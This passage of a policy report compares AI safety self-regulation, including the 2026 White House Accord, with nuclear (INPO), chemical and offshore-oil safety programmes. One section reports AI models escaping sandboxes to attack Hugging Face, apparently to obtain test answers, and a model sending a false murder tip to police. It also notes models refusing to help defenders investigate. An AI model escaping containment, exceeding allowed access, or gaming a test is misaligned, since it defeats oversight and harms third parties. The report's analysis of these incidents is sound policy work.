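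Wider participation adds to the delay. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. When people cannot attend regularly, their replacements reopen questions that the group had nearly settled. Another interviewee contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards for large technology companies with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours a week. Broad membership may therefore give a standard less legitimacy than it appears to.

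Some of the most important companies barely take part. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from the formal bodies. Makers of phones or network equipment need common standards for their products to work together, but an AI company can sell a chatbot without any. Few companies had adopted the existing AI standards. Several interviewees felt overwhelmed by competing documents, including those from the Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons and government institutes.

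Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal bodies write standards for well-understood matters, such as how a company should organise its risk management, while consortia and government institutes work out the details of testing new models. For instance, a standard might require a company to test for jailbreaks without specifying the test, which would come from a benchmark that MLCommons can update.

This already happens to some extent. MLCommons and Partnership on AI have formal links to the international committee on AI standards, and MLCommons took its definition of a jailbreak from a forthcoming revision of an international standard. In Roberts and Ziosi's assessment, government AI safety institutes appear to have weaker links.

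Fairness is hard to generalise from because countries disagree about what it means. One interviewee noted that applying an American rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring would be illegal in Britain. Hardly anyone thinks that an AI agent should break into other companies' computers, so that principle should be easier to agree on, though the argument about speed applies to both subjects.

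A bigger worry is that this division of labour leaves the newest and most dangerous problems to bodies that companies control. Roberts and Ziosi recognise part of this problem. A newer organisation displaced ISO in writing the internet's standards, which companies wanted because their networks could not connect without them. But safety standards mostly protect other people, so companies have less reason to write strict ones unless someone pressures them.

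### From the Hugging Face attack to the White House Accord

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had weakened their tendency to refuse such tasks and restricted their network access. The models found a way onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

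| Date | Days since OpenAI's disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 0 | OpenAI says that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 24 July | 3 | AI executives call for more details |
| 27 July | 6 | Nvidia and others announce a new alliance |
| 4 August | 14 | The White House reviews a plan for testing models with AI companies |
| 6 August | 16 | Meta has joined Anthropic and OpenAI in reporting an incident |
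| 26 August | 36 | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports |
| 29 September | 70 | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 3 December | 135 | The White House and the companies agree on deadlines |
| 31 December | 163 | Deadline for hiring external auditors |
| 31 January 2027 | 194 | Deadline for minimum internal standards |

OpenAI's first account was brief, and executives wanted to know more (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had asked the security company CrowdStrike to help establish what the models had done. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own findings. According to Forlini's article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the main reports appeared on 26 August, but OpenAI still left some questions unanswered.

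By then it was clear that other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic eventually reported four cases in which its Claude models had got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) includes another case, in which a Claude model that was meant to invent and carry out sample tasks on web pages sent a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police site.

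The government was already working on its own norm. In June, President Trump had ordered officials to develop a voluntary arrangement for examining powerful models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House went over the result with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to it. Smaller developers were unhappy, according to Fortune, and much of the industry did not know which models the arrangement covered or who would get early access to them. Drafting the norm in private took about two months, but companies that are not allowed to read it have no way to follow it.

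The Accord is a public, two-page document that Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the companies and the White House added in December.

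| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a plan by 31 December; have minimum standards in place by 31 January |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form it by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
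| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The attack on Hugging Face clearly influenced this text. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which would be an odd priority without the summer's disclosures. But the incident was not the only cause. Republic World also reports that technology executives had suggested slowing frontier model development because of the risk of losing control.

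The companies took only seventy days, compared with 18 months at ISO, because they agreed on principles and put off nearly everything that would make those principles precise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. An auditor has to assess whether a company's controls work "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. A firm with modest controls that work perfectly could therefore get a better report than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail.

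The December deadlines make the first promises easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies need to hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and much will depend on how much access they get. The wording on boards is also weaker than the rest. The companies "will aim to" have a committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement that Reuters quotes.

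The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. It states that turning the measures into law may make sense later. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which gives them a way to revise the norm, but they announced no date for reviewing the Accord itself.

### Did existing consortia play any part?

There is little public sign that they did. OpenAI named a security company and two research organisations as its outside help, but no consortium. The Frontier Model Forum's publications list had nothing on the incident as of 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The Accord's four layers include no role for the Forum, Partnership on AI or MLCommons.

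The Forum may have helped in private. OpenAI could have used the members' information-sharing channel to tell Anthropic and Meta what to look for, though nobody has said that it did.

The Forum had at least identified the general subject in time. On 3 June, seven weeks before the disclosure, it published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a preliminary overview that discusses how an agent's permissions and access to tools can contain a security problem or make it worse. This brief did not prevent the attack. The Forum had published another brief, on incident reporting, three weeks before this one. Both could have supplied material for a norm, but it was at the White House that chief executives went beyond guidance and made a commitment.

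The consortium that responded most visibly was the Open Secure AI Alliance, a new group formed under Nvidia's lead. It develops and shares open AI tools for defending against cyberattacks. It had 27 founding members, according to Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders' hands* (2026), and built on existing work at the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation. Those older bodies therefore contributed indirectly to the response, though not to the Accord.

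The alliance instead saw the attack as proof that defenders need open models they can run themselves. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the leading American models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

That is a fair reading of what happened to Hugging Face, but it also serves the members' interests. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that many of them had just signed a letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which mostly sell closed models, were not in the alliance at its launch, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. One group of companies responded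 to the attack by promising audits and another by arguing for open models, so it matters a great deal who joins the working group.

The Accord also includes two companies outside the Forum, xAI and Nvidia, but not Forum members Amazon and Microsoft. The signatories now need to agree on what counts as an adequate control and how an auditor should test it. Four of them already discuss such questions in the Forum, which could offer drafts to xAI and Nvidia, unless the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI takes over the work.

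## Why did nuclear operators comply with standards they set for themselves?

The companies behind the White House Accord have only just promised to hire auditors, whereas American nuclear operators have let a private body inspect their plants since the early 1980s. This body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), also grades the plants. The operators fund it, and their executives run its board. No law requires them to join, but according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company with legal authority to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had been a member continuously since INPO was founded.

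INPO grew out of the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a reactor partly melted down. Its founders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, that by April and May many in the industry had seen the need for a way to help each other focus on safety. A presidential commission on the accident recommended strict regulation but also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities created INPO that December.

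Nuclear operators feared for their collective reputation, as Rees found, but they also had money at stake. Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, points to the Price-Anderson Act, the law on liability for nuclear accidents, which in effect made plant owners insure each other. An owner with a spotless record could therefore have to pay for an accident caused by another owner's carelessness.

### From a fault to a grade

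INPO's work starts with small faults. One station found scratches on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, which powers safety equipment if the grid fails. The damage could have disabled the generator. The station reported it, so other stations could inspect their own generators before any broke down.

By 2007, American plants were sending INPO more than 2,000 such reports a year, or 30 to 40 per station, usually within 50 days of the event. Analysts screened the reports for significance and looked for problems that could occur elsewhere. They then issued warnings at three levels of seriousness. Members had to evaluate the recommendations in the most serious warnings and take appropriate action. INPO expected them to review the other two kinds and decide for themselves what to do.

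A team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant about every two years, partly to check whether it has carried out those recommendations. While going through INPO's advice on transformers during one visit, the team found a fault that would probably have destroyed one of the plant's transformers. The team also watches operators handle emergencies in a simulator and looks at maintenance, training and management.

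In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It reported that about a third of an inspection team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. The job takes five or six weeks, including preparation and review. Peer inspectors are hard to fool because someone who runs a similar control room knows where people cut corners. They also take ideas back to their own plants.

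Each plant then gets a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5. INPO began grading overall performance after a meeting of chief executives in 1983, and at first told each executive only their own plant's grade. By the time of the National Commission's study, INPO's president was reading out every plant's grade to all 26 chief executives in a private room at their annual conference.

| Grade | Share of plants, around 2010 | What follows |
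|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Public congratulations at the conference dinner |
| 2 | 40–50% | No special treatment |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% | The chief executive usually tells the others how the plant will improve; a 4 requires an explanation on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | Supposed to trigger a shutdown |

### What can happen to a poor performer?

The meeting of chief executives is meant to share facts rather than to shame anyone, but explaining a rating of 4 there is probably uncomfortable. The meeting also brings help. Other companies may offer to lend staff to a struggling plant, and INPO can set up a special board to follow its progress.

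If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board of directors. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company. As of 2007, it had never suspended a company, partly because a suspended company would have trouble getting insurance.

Most owners insure their plants with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own. It covers damage to the plant and part of the cost of buying electricity elsewhere while a reactor is out of service. Insurance can make an owner less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. The nuclear insurer relies on INPO for much of this prevention work. The insurer's staff can read INPO's plant grades at INPO's office, and the insurer charges lower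 premiums for plants with better grades.

An owner that leaves INPO has to tell the insurer and show that it has arranged equally good oversight. No owner had tried to leave by 2011, and the National Commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss dropping any that did. So although the law doesn't require membership, owners can hardly avoid it in practice. The Commission gave no figures for the discounts that come with better grades, so it is harder to say how much a better grade is worth to a company that already belongs.

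The NRC, unlike INPO, can fine an operator or close its plant. Since August 1990, the NRC's inspectors at each plant have had to read INPO's reports on it, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by Congress's auditors. The inspectors may not take copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action. But an operator that ignores INPO's criticism has to assume that the NRC knows about the same fault, or soon will.

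For training, by contrast, a separate board decides whether to accredit each plant's programmes, and no more than two of its five sitting members may come from utilities. The NRC accepts this accreditation as meeting its own training rules, so a plant that lost it would face a legal problem as well as embarrassment. In 2006, the board renewed 148 of the 160 programmes it considered and put the other 12, at two stations, on probation. Both stations made expensive improvements and passed.

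### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric withstood most of this pressure for three years. The fullest account is a letter that Zack Pate, then INPO's president, wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. The company's president passed the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors told the company's two top executives that performance was declining at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. A year later, they gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Lee Everett, that standards there were "unacceptably low". In April 1986, Pate met Everett and Austin privately after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Operators at other plants had already made similar mistakes, but Peach Bottom had not trained its staff to avoid them. INPO saw some improvement that autumn and raised the grade to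 4.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Accounts differ on INPO's role. The National Commission, which drew on Rees's history of INPO, wrote that INPO's inspectors had reported sleeping workers and that their concerns prompted the order.

The official papers give a different account. Stello, the NRC's most senior staff official, explained in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) that the agency acted after checking information it had received that month. On the day of the order, the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* also reported that the NRC had acted on a tip. Pate's letter identifies the whistleblowers as six General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its operators more professional. They complained to the company's managers first and went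 to the NRC when nothing changed.

Pate's chronology first mentions sleeping operators when it reaches the shutdown, after more than two years of INPO visits. INPO had correctly diagnosed weak management but seems to have missed the most alarming result. A rating of 5 did not trigger a shutdown in those days, and Peach Bottom stayed open for nearly 15 months after receiving one.

INPO mattered more after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric blamed the plant's operators, but Pate and a panel of industry experts told its executives that the trouble began at headquarters. In September 1987, the executives still gave the NRC the impression that the problems were mostly confined to the plant. The NRC's chairman severely scolded them in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO's inspectors returned that month and graded the plant 5 again. When they presented their findings,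 Everett asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In December, INPO asked Austin's company to share its internal investigation. The company refused until Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. It then let an INPO manager read the interviews at headquarters. Witnesses described rubber-band fights in the control room and a time when everyone there was asleep.

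In a letter a month later, Pate wrote that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs but apparently had not held anyone at headquarters accountable. He asked that copies go to every director, the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, so that everyone with power over the company would read the same criticism.

Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January with the comment that it raised "no new substantive issues", and resigned five days later. Everett retired in April. These dates come from Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group critical of the industry, which nonetheless attributes Everett's departure directly to INPO's criticism. The NRC's records confirm the turnover. The company elected a new president in March, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988), and he later also became chief executive. By March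 1989, the company had replaced managers at every level from shift manager to chief executive, and about half of the replacements came from outside, as Pate had urged. The plant restarted the next month.

INPO therefore helped bring down the company's leadership, but only after the regulator had made delay very expensive. Bad grades and private letters had achieved little while the plant was still making money. The shutdown cost about $250 million, including $168 million for replacement electricity, according to figures that Three Mile Island Alert took from a local newspaper. The NRC's fine, a record at the time, was only $1.25 million. The NRC concluded that the company responded fully only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations".

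The affair showed operators that INPO would go over a chief executive's head, and the National Commission treats the case as the moment when INPO acquired real power. This may partly explain why later grades and letters had more effect than the ones Everett received.

### Did plants get safer because of INPO?

American plants certainly ran much better after 1980. INPO's figures are medians, except for injuries, which are for the whole industry.

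| Measure | 1980 | 1990 | 1995 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation | 7.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Share of full output that a reactor was able to supply | 63% | 72% | 83% | 90% |
| Workers' combined radiation dose per boiling-water reactor (man-rem a year) | 859 | 446 | 256 | 129 |
| Workplace injuries per 200,000 hours worked | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

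An automatic shutdown is a safety system working as intended, but frequent shutdowns mean that something keeps going wrong. The median in 2006 was zero, so at least half of the reactors had no automatic shutdowns that year.

These measures are easy to count, and most of them also affect profits. They reveal less about rare, severe dangers, and INPO's charts don't include serious near misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed a poor safety culture, and every American plant carried out the recommendations it issued afterwards. But INPO had not given any plant a 5, its worst grade, since the late 1980s, so Davis-Besse never received one.

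It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Regulation also changed at the same time. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats Three Mile Island as a natural experiment that suddenly and permanently made NRC regulation more intense. State regulators also became more likely to stop utilities from charging customers for operating costs. Stricter rules and pressure on costs could each have led utilities to run their reactors better, with or without INPO.

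New equipment helped too. Leaking steam generators caused many problems in the early 1980s, and INPO itself attributes later improvements partly to their replacement.

Ownership is easier to study because it changed at some plants and not others. About half of America's commercial reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity on the market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved and the plants generated more electricity after the sales, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

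Hausman compared the change at plants that were sold with the change at plants that were not. Suppose incidents fell from 10 a year to 5 at the sold plants and from 10 to 7 at the others. The sold plants would probably have had a drop of 3 anyway, so the sales would account for only the other 2. INPO's contribution would be part of that drop of 3, not separated from the contributions of the NRC and better equipment.

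The sales can't explain most of the improvement, because they began only in the late 1990s. By 1995, plants had achieved 88% of the fall in automatic shutdowns shown in the table, 72% of the rise in available output and 83% of the fall in radiation dose. But Hausman's result suggests that profit can support safety, since an independent owner loses revenue whenever a reactor stops. That incentive may weaken as plants age. Hausman also noted that some plants could face long-term profitability problems, and an owner who expects to close a plant soon has less reason to maintain it.

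The best evidence for INPO comes from NRC staff who ran special management inspections in the early 1980s. They told the GAO that INPO's evaluations were similar but more comprehensive. The NRC carried out 10 of these inspections in 1981, then cut them to three to six a year because INPO was doing the same work. Together with cases like the faulty transformer, this makes it likely that INPO prevented some accidents, though nobody can say how many.

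Devanney goes further and argues that INPO's experienced operators knew what to look for, while the NRC's inspectors mostly did paperwork. Peach Bottom doesn't fit that view very well, because although INPO understood the company's management better than the company did, closing the plant took whistleblowers and a regulator with legal powers.

### What does secrecy cost the public?

INPO keeps its evaluations and its warnings to the industry confidential, so the public can end up knowing less than if INPO didn't exist. The GAO found about 12 occasions over two years when the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the plants privately. The NRC published about 90 notices a year, so it withheld roughly one in 16 of those it would otherwise have issued.

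In one case from February 1990, NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly adjusted relief valves, which had caused trouble at three plants over several years. INPO sent out its own report first, and the staff dropped theirs. Operators still learned about the valves, but people living near a plant could have read only the operators' official reports of individual events, not the conclusion that other plants might have the same fault. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had sent out its own report.

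INPO replied that publicity would make operators less candid. Its officials told the GAO that a utility expecting to read its evaluation in a newspaper would defend itself, and might aim to meet the legal minimum rather than exceed it. This is plausible, and aviation's confidential reporting system relies on similar reasoning. But secrecy does not guarantee candour. Philadelphia Electric was defensive for years when few outsiders could read INPO's criticism.

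As with the airlines' voluntary reports, secrecy is easier to justify for an employee's account of a mistake than for a plant's overall grade, which neighbours have good reason to want to know. INPO also kept its evaluations from some insurers but not others. In 1991, the insurer that covered the owners' own losses could read them, while the companies that insured the owners against claims from the public did not receive them.

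Confidentiality survived several challenges. In September 1988, Pennsylvania's government ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release their files on Peach Bottom. The company appealed, and in February 1989 it agreed to let state officials see confidential material. In 1990, a federal court ruled that the NRC could keep INPO's event reports secret, because the agency would be less effective if it broke its promise of confidentiality.

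Operators continued to share information after electricity markets opened to competition. INPO's rules forbid members to use what they learn for commercial advantage, and members try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. The 2,000 reports a year suggest that operators still trusted the system in 2007, although the count doesn't measure how frank the reports were. By 2011, INPO was removing plants' names from lessons before posting them for the rest of the industry. It also notified the NRC when it found serious problems at a particular plant.

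Secrecy has had a drawback for INPO as well. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that people outside the utilities sometimes don't understand what INPO has contributed, and that INPO is now eager to show them.

### Do operators' standards suit operators?

INPO writes its standards with the companies that must meet them. In 2007, all 14 of its directors were chief executives or presidents of member utilities. Outsiders sat on an advisory council with no decision-making power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

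INPO answers that its standards often go beyond what the law requires and make no allowance for a member's circumstances, such as a union agreement. Operators also have good reason to want strict standards for each other, since an accident would hurt them all. Industry funding also lets INPO hire experts at the salaries utilities offer, which government agencies often cannot match.

These replies address carelessness better than blind spots. An association of managers may be too ready to believe that good management solves everything. Pate's letter criticised Philadelphia Electric for planning too many independent checks on its staff, because these would undermine the authority of the managers in charge. Pate even suggested that operators had behaved worse because they resented the General Electric engineers, who were the outsiders who exposed the problem. Pennsylvania's lawyers, who reviewed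 the restart plan in June 1988, wanted the independent assessors to have more independence.

An outside regulator can correct such blind spots if it inspects enough to find them. In 2025, after a new law and an executive order, NRC officials presented plans to cut the agency's routine inspection procedures from 47 to 30. The plans would combine 21 procedures on reactor safety into 12, and inspectors had already begun examining the minimum number of items in each. Fewer NRC checks would make the public more dependent on evaluations it cannot read, and give operators less reason to fear that the regulator will find problems they have failed to fix.

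## Why did similar programmes in chemicals and offshore oil achieve less?

Chemical makers and offshore oil companies also set up joint safety programmes after disasters, but neither had inspections or penalties as strong as the nuclear industry's. The chemical programme is easier to judge because American law requires plants to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could compare what members promised with what their plants released.

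### What did Responsible Care ask of its members?

Canadian chemical companies started Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The American version dates from October 1989, nearly five years after the Bhopal disaster. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, requires it of every member. Its members, about 180 companies, produced most of the industry's output, but most chemical firms were small and did not belong.

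The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices in total. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, the safety of industrial processes, employees' health, distribution, and the safe handling of products by customers. They specified what companies had to do but not what they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but didn't specify an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

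Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first, companies had no deadline, and only a consultant knew how any one company was doing. The association's policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

Oversight did get stricter. Nash recounts in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the association gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice and began giving a board committee the names of slow companies. In 2000 it decided to rank its 191 members on parts of their performance and show the ranking to all of them. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. From 1994, members could also invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to review their systems, and about half had done so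 by July 2000. But each company owned the team's report and decided who could read it.

### Which companies joined?

A programme that promises a good reputation but checks very little will appeal most to firms that need a better reputation. Economists call this adverse selection. King and Lenox tested for it with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

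King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a tonne of arsenic counted for far more than a tonne of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Members tended to be large firms that specialised in chemicals, and their names were better known, which King and Lenox checked by asking business students which companies they recognised. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also polluted more than similar firms in the same line of business, and more of them worked in the dirtier parts of the industry.

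This doesn't prove that they joined to hide something, because dirty firms also have more to learn from competitors, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes and found signs that a credible threat of expulsion discourages dirtier firms from joining.

### Did members clean up faster?

Members differed from other firms before they joined, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Whatever the programme did, a member might improve quickly because it still had easy improvements to make, or slowly because its processes were hard to clean up.

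King and Lenox dealt with this in two ways. They first compared members with non-members between 1990 and 1996, allowing for size, specialisation, public visibility and how much each firm already polluted. Members improved more slowly, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year. King and Lenox then compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between firms. This also suggested that members improved more slowly, but few firms joined or left in those years, so the estimate is imprecise and the result could easily have been chance.

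Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in the decade from 1987, so a company could truthfully report great progress while doing no better than other firms. After 1989 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped most by turning campaigners' attention to non-members.

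Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more carefully with the problem of who joins. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, and looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft of the study uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana then enters the programme because of pressure in New Jersey. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme should isolate the effect of membership.

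On this estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants in the study was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline. The method assumes that Dow's engineers in New Jersey don't teach their colleagues in Louisiana how to cut emissions, which seems doubtful for a well-run company. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used other factors that influenced joining, such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

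The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found no clear average effect in most versions of the analysis and increases of 7–9% in several others. But neither the draft nor the published article found that membership cut pollution, and King and Lenox didn't either. Because all three analyses used somewhat different methods and found no reduction, the early programme is unlikely to have had a large benefit.

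King and Lenox argue that a shared reputation differs from a real fishery. Overfishing reduces fishermen's own catch, but a trade association can improve a reputation by changing what people think of the industry instead of what the industry does. Membership also made careful and careless firms look alike, which reduced the pressure on the careless ones.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The programme may have done better on accidents, which had frightened the public in the first place. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, but members also ran more dangerous plants, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many accidents the same plants would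 have had outside the programme.

| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members' plants, as recorded | 1.12 |
| Members' plants, as recorded | 1.59 |
| Members' plants in the model, with the programme | 1.32 |
| Members' plants in the model, without the programme | 4.31 |

The model's estimate is therefore that the programme prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69%. For that to be true, members' plants must have been nearly four times as dangerous as other plants to begin with. The result is also statistically significant only at a lenient threshold, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but perhaps far fewer than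 the first estimate.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think companies had more incentive to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. An accident costs a company money in damages and insurance, and a chief executive who has to sign a safety report may take more care to prevent one. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment, and many of the pollutants were unregulated, so a company might gain nothing from it. A programme without penalties can remind managers to take steps that already save the company money. An AI consortium of the same kind could probably get its members to fix an embarrassing jailbreak, but it would struggle to get them to delay a profitable model.

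### Why did outside certification change so little?

The trade association accepted some of the criticism. Yosie defended Responsible Care in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. From 2005, every member had to have independent auditors certify its management system.

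This looked like the remedy that King and Lenox had recommended, and two later studies tested it. Both compared the change at members' plants with the change at other plants over the same period, as Hausman did with reactors, and both accounted for the fact that companies chose whether to belong. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

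These studies had only about five years of data from after certification began, so they may have missed small or slow effects. Another problem was that auditors checked management systems, and a company can have a complete, well-documented system and still pollute heavily. Nash noticed this weakness in the older voluntary reviews, which confirmed that a company had a written plan for transport accidents without judging whether the plan worked.

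Responsible Care members' results didn't visibly improve after the programme added audits. This also weakens the case that audits explain why ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, did better than the early version of Responsible Care.

Chemical distributors, which store and deliver what the manufacturers make, went further. Their association removed three companies in 1995 for refusing an early check. It made outside audits compulsory in 1998 and removed nine more companies that refused them. The pressure came from customers and suppliers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to inspect their distributors, and the distributors preferred one common audit to separate inspections by each manufacturer.

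Nash concludes that codes may work best when large companies enforce them on the firms they trade with. A manufacturer can stop using a distributor whose safety record it dislikes, whereas a trade association that expels a member loses that member's fees. Nash describes an earlier study of 16 mid-sized manufacturers in which some managers admitted that Responsible Care had barely changed their own operations, yet all 16 companies had started auditing the firms that transported their chemicals. No study had shown by then that the distributors' stricter rules made them safer.

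### Why did the oil industry keep safety inside its lobby?

In April 2010, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. In a survey of the rig owner's crews a few weeks earlier, 46% thought some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. After the blowout, the government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf for months, which hurt companies with good safety records as well as BP.

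The National Commission on the spill admired the nuclear operators' institute and recommended in January 2011 that oil companies create a similar body. It insisted that this body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, because the lobby had a record of opposing stricter safety rules.

The industry gave the job to the American Petroleum Institute anyway. The lobby group had also written the industry's environmental code in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill. In March 2011 it announced the Center for Offshore Safety, which is part of the institute and governed by industry executives. The Center accredits the firms that audit members' safety management systems, collects data on accidents and near misses, and shares the lessons. Its annual reports give figures for the members as a group, so the public can't tell which companies are dangerous. Unlike INPO,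 it doesn't grade each company in front of its rivals' chief executives.

Federal rules give the Center an advantage that Responsible Care lacked in its early years. They require offshore operators to have a safety management system, to let an accredited outside firm lead the audits, and to send the results to the regulator, so an operator can't escape the audits by leaving the Center.

The offshore oil industry has a reasonable defence. The American Petroleum Institute had been writing technical standards for decades and kept that work apart from its lobbying, and federal regulations already relied on many of the standards. Offshore drilling is also harder to grade than nuclear power, because a reactor stays in one place under one operator for decades while an offshore well is a temporary project that several companies share. On the Deepwater Horizon, BP was in charge of the well, Transocean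 owned the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement. Oil companies also compete for drilling rights and want to protect their technology.

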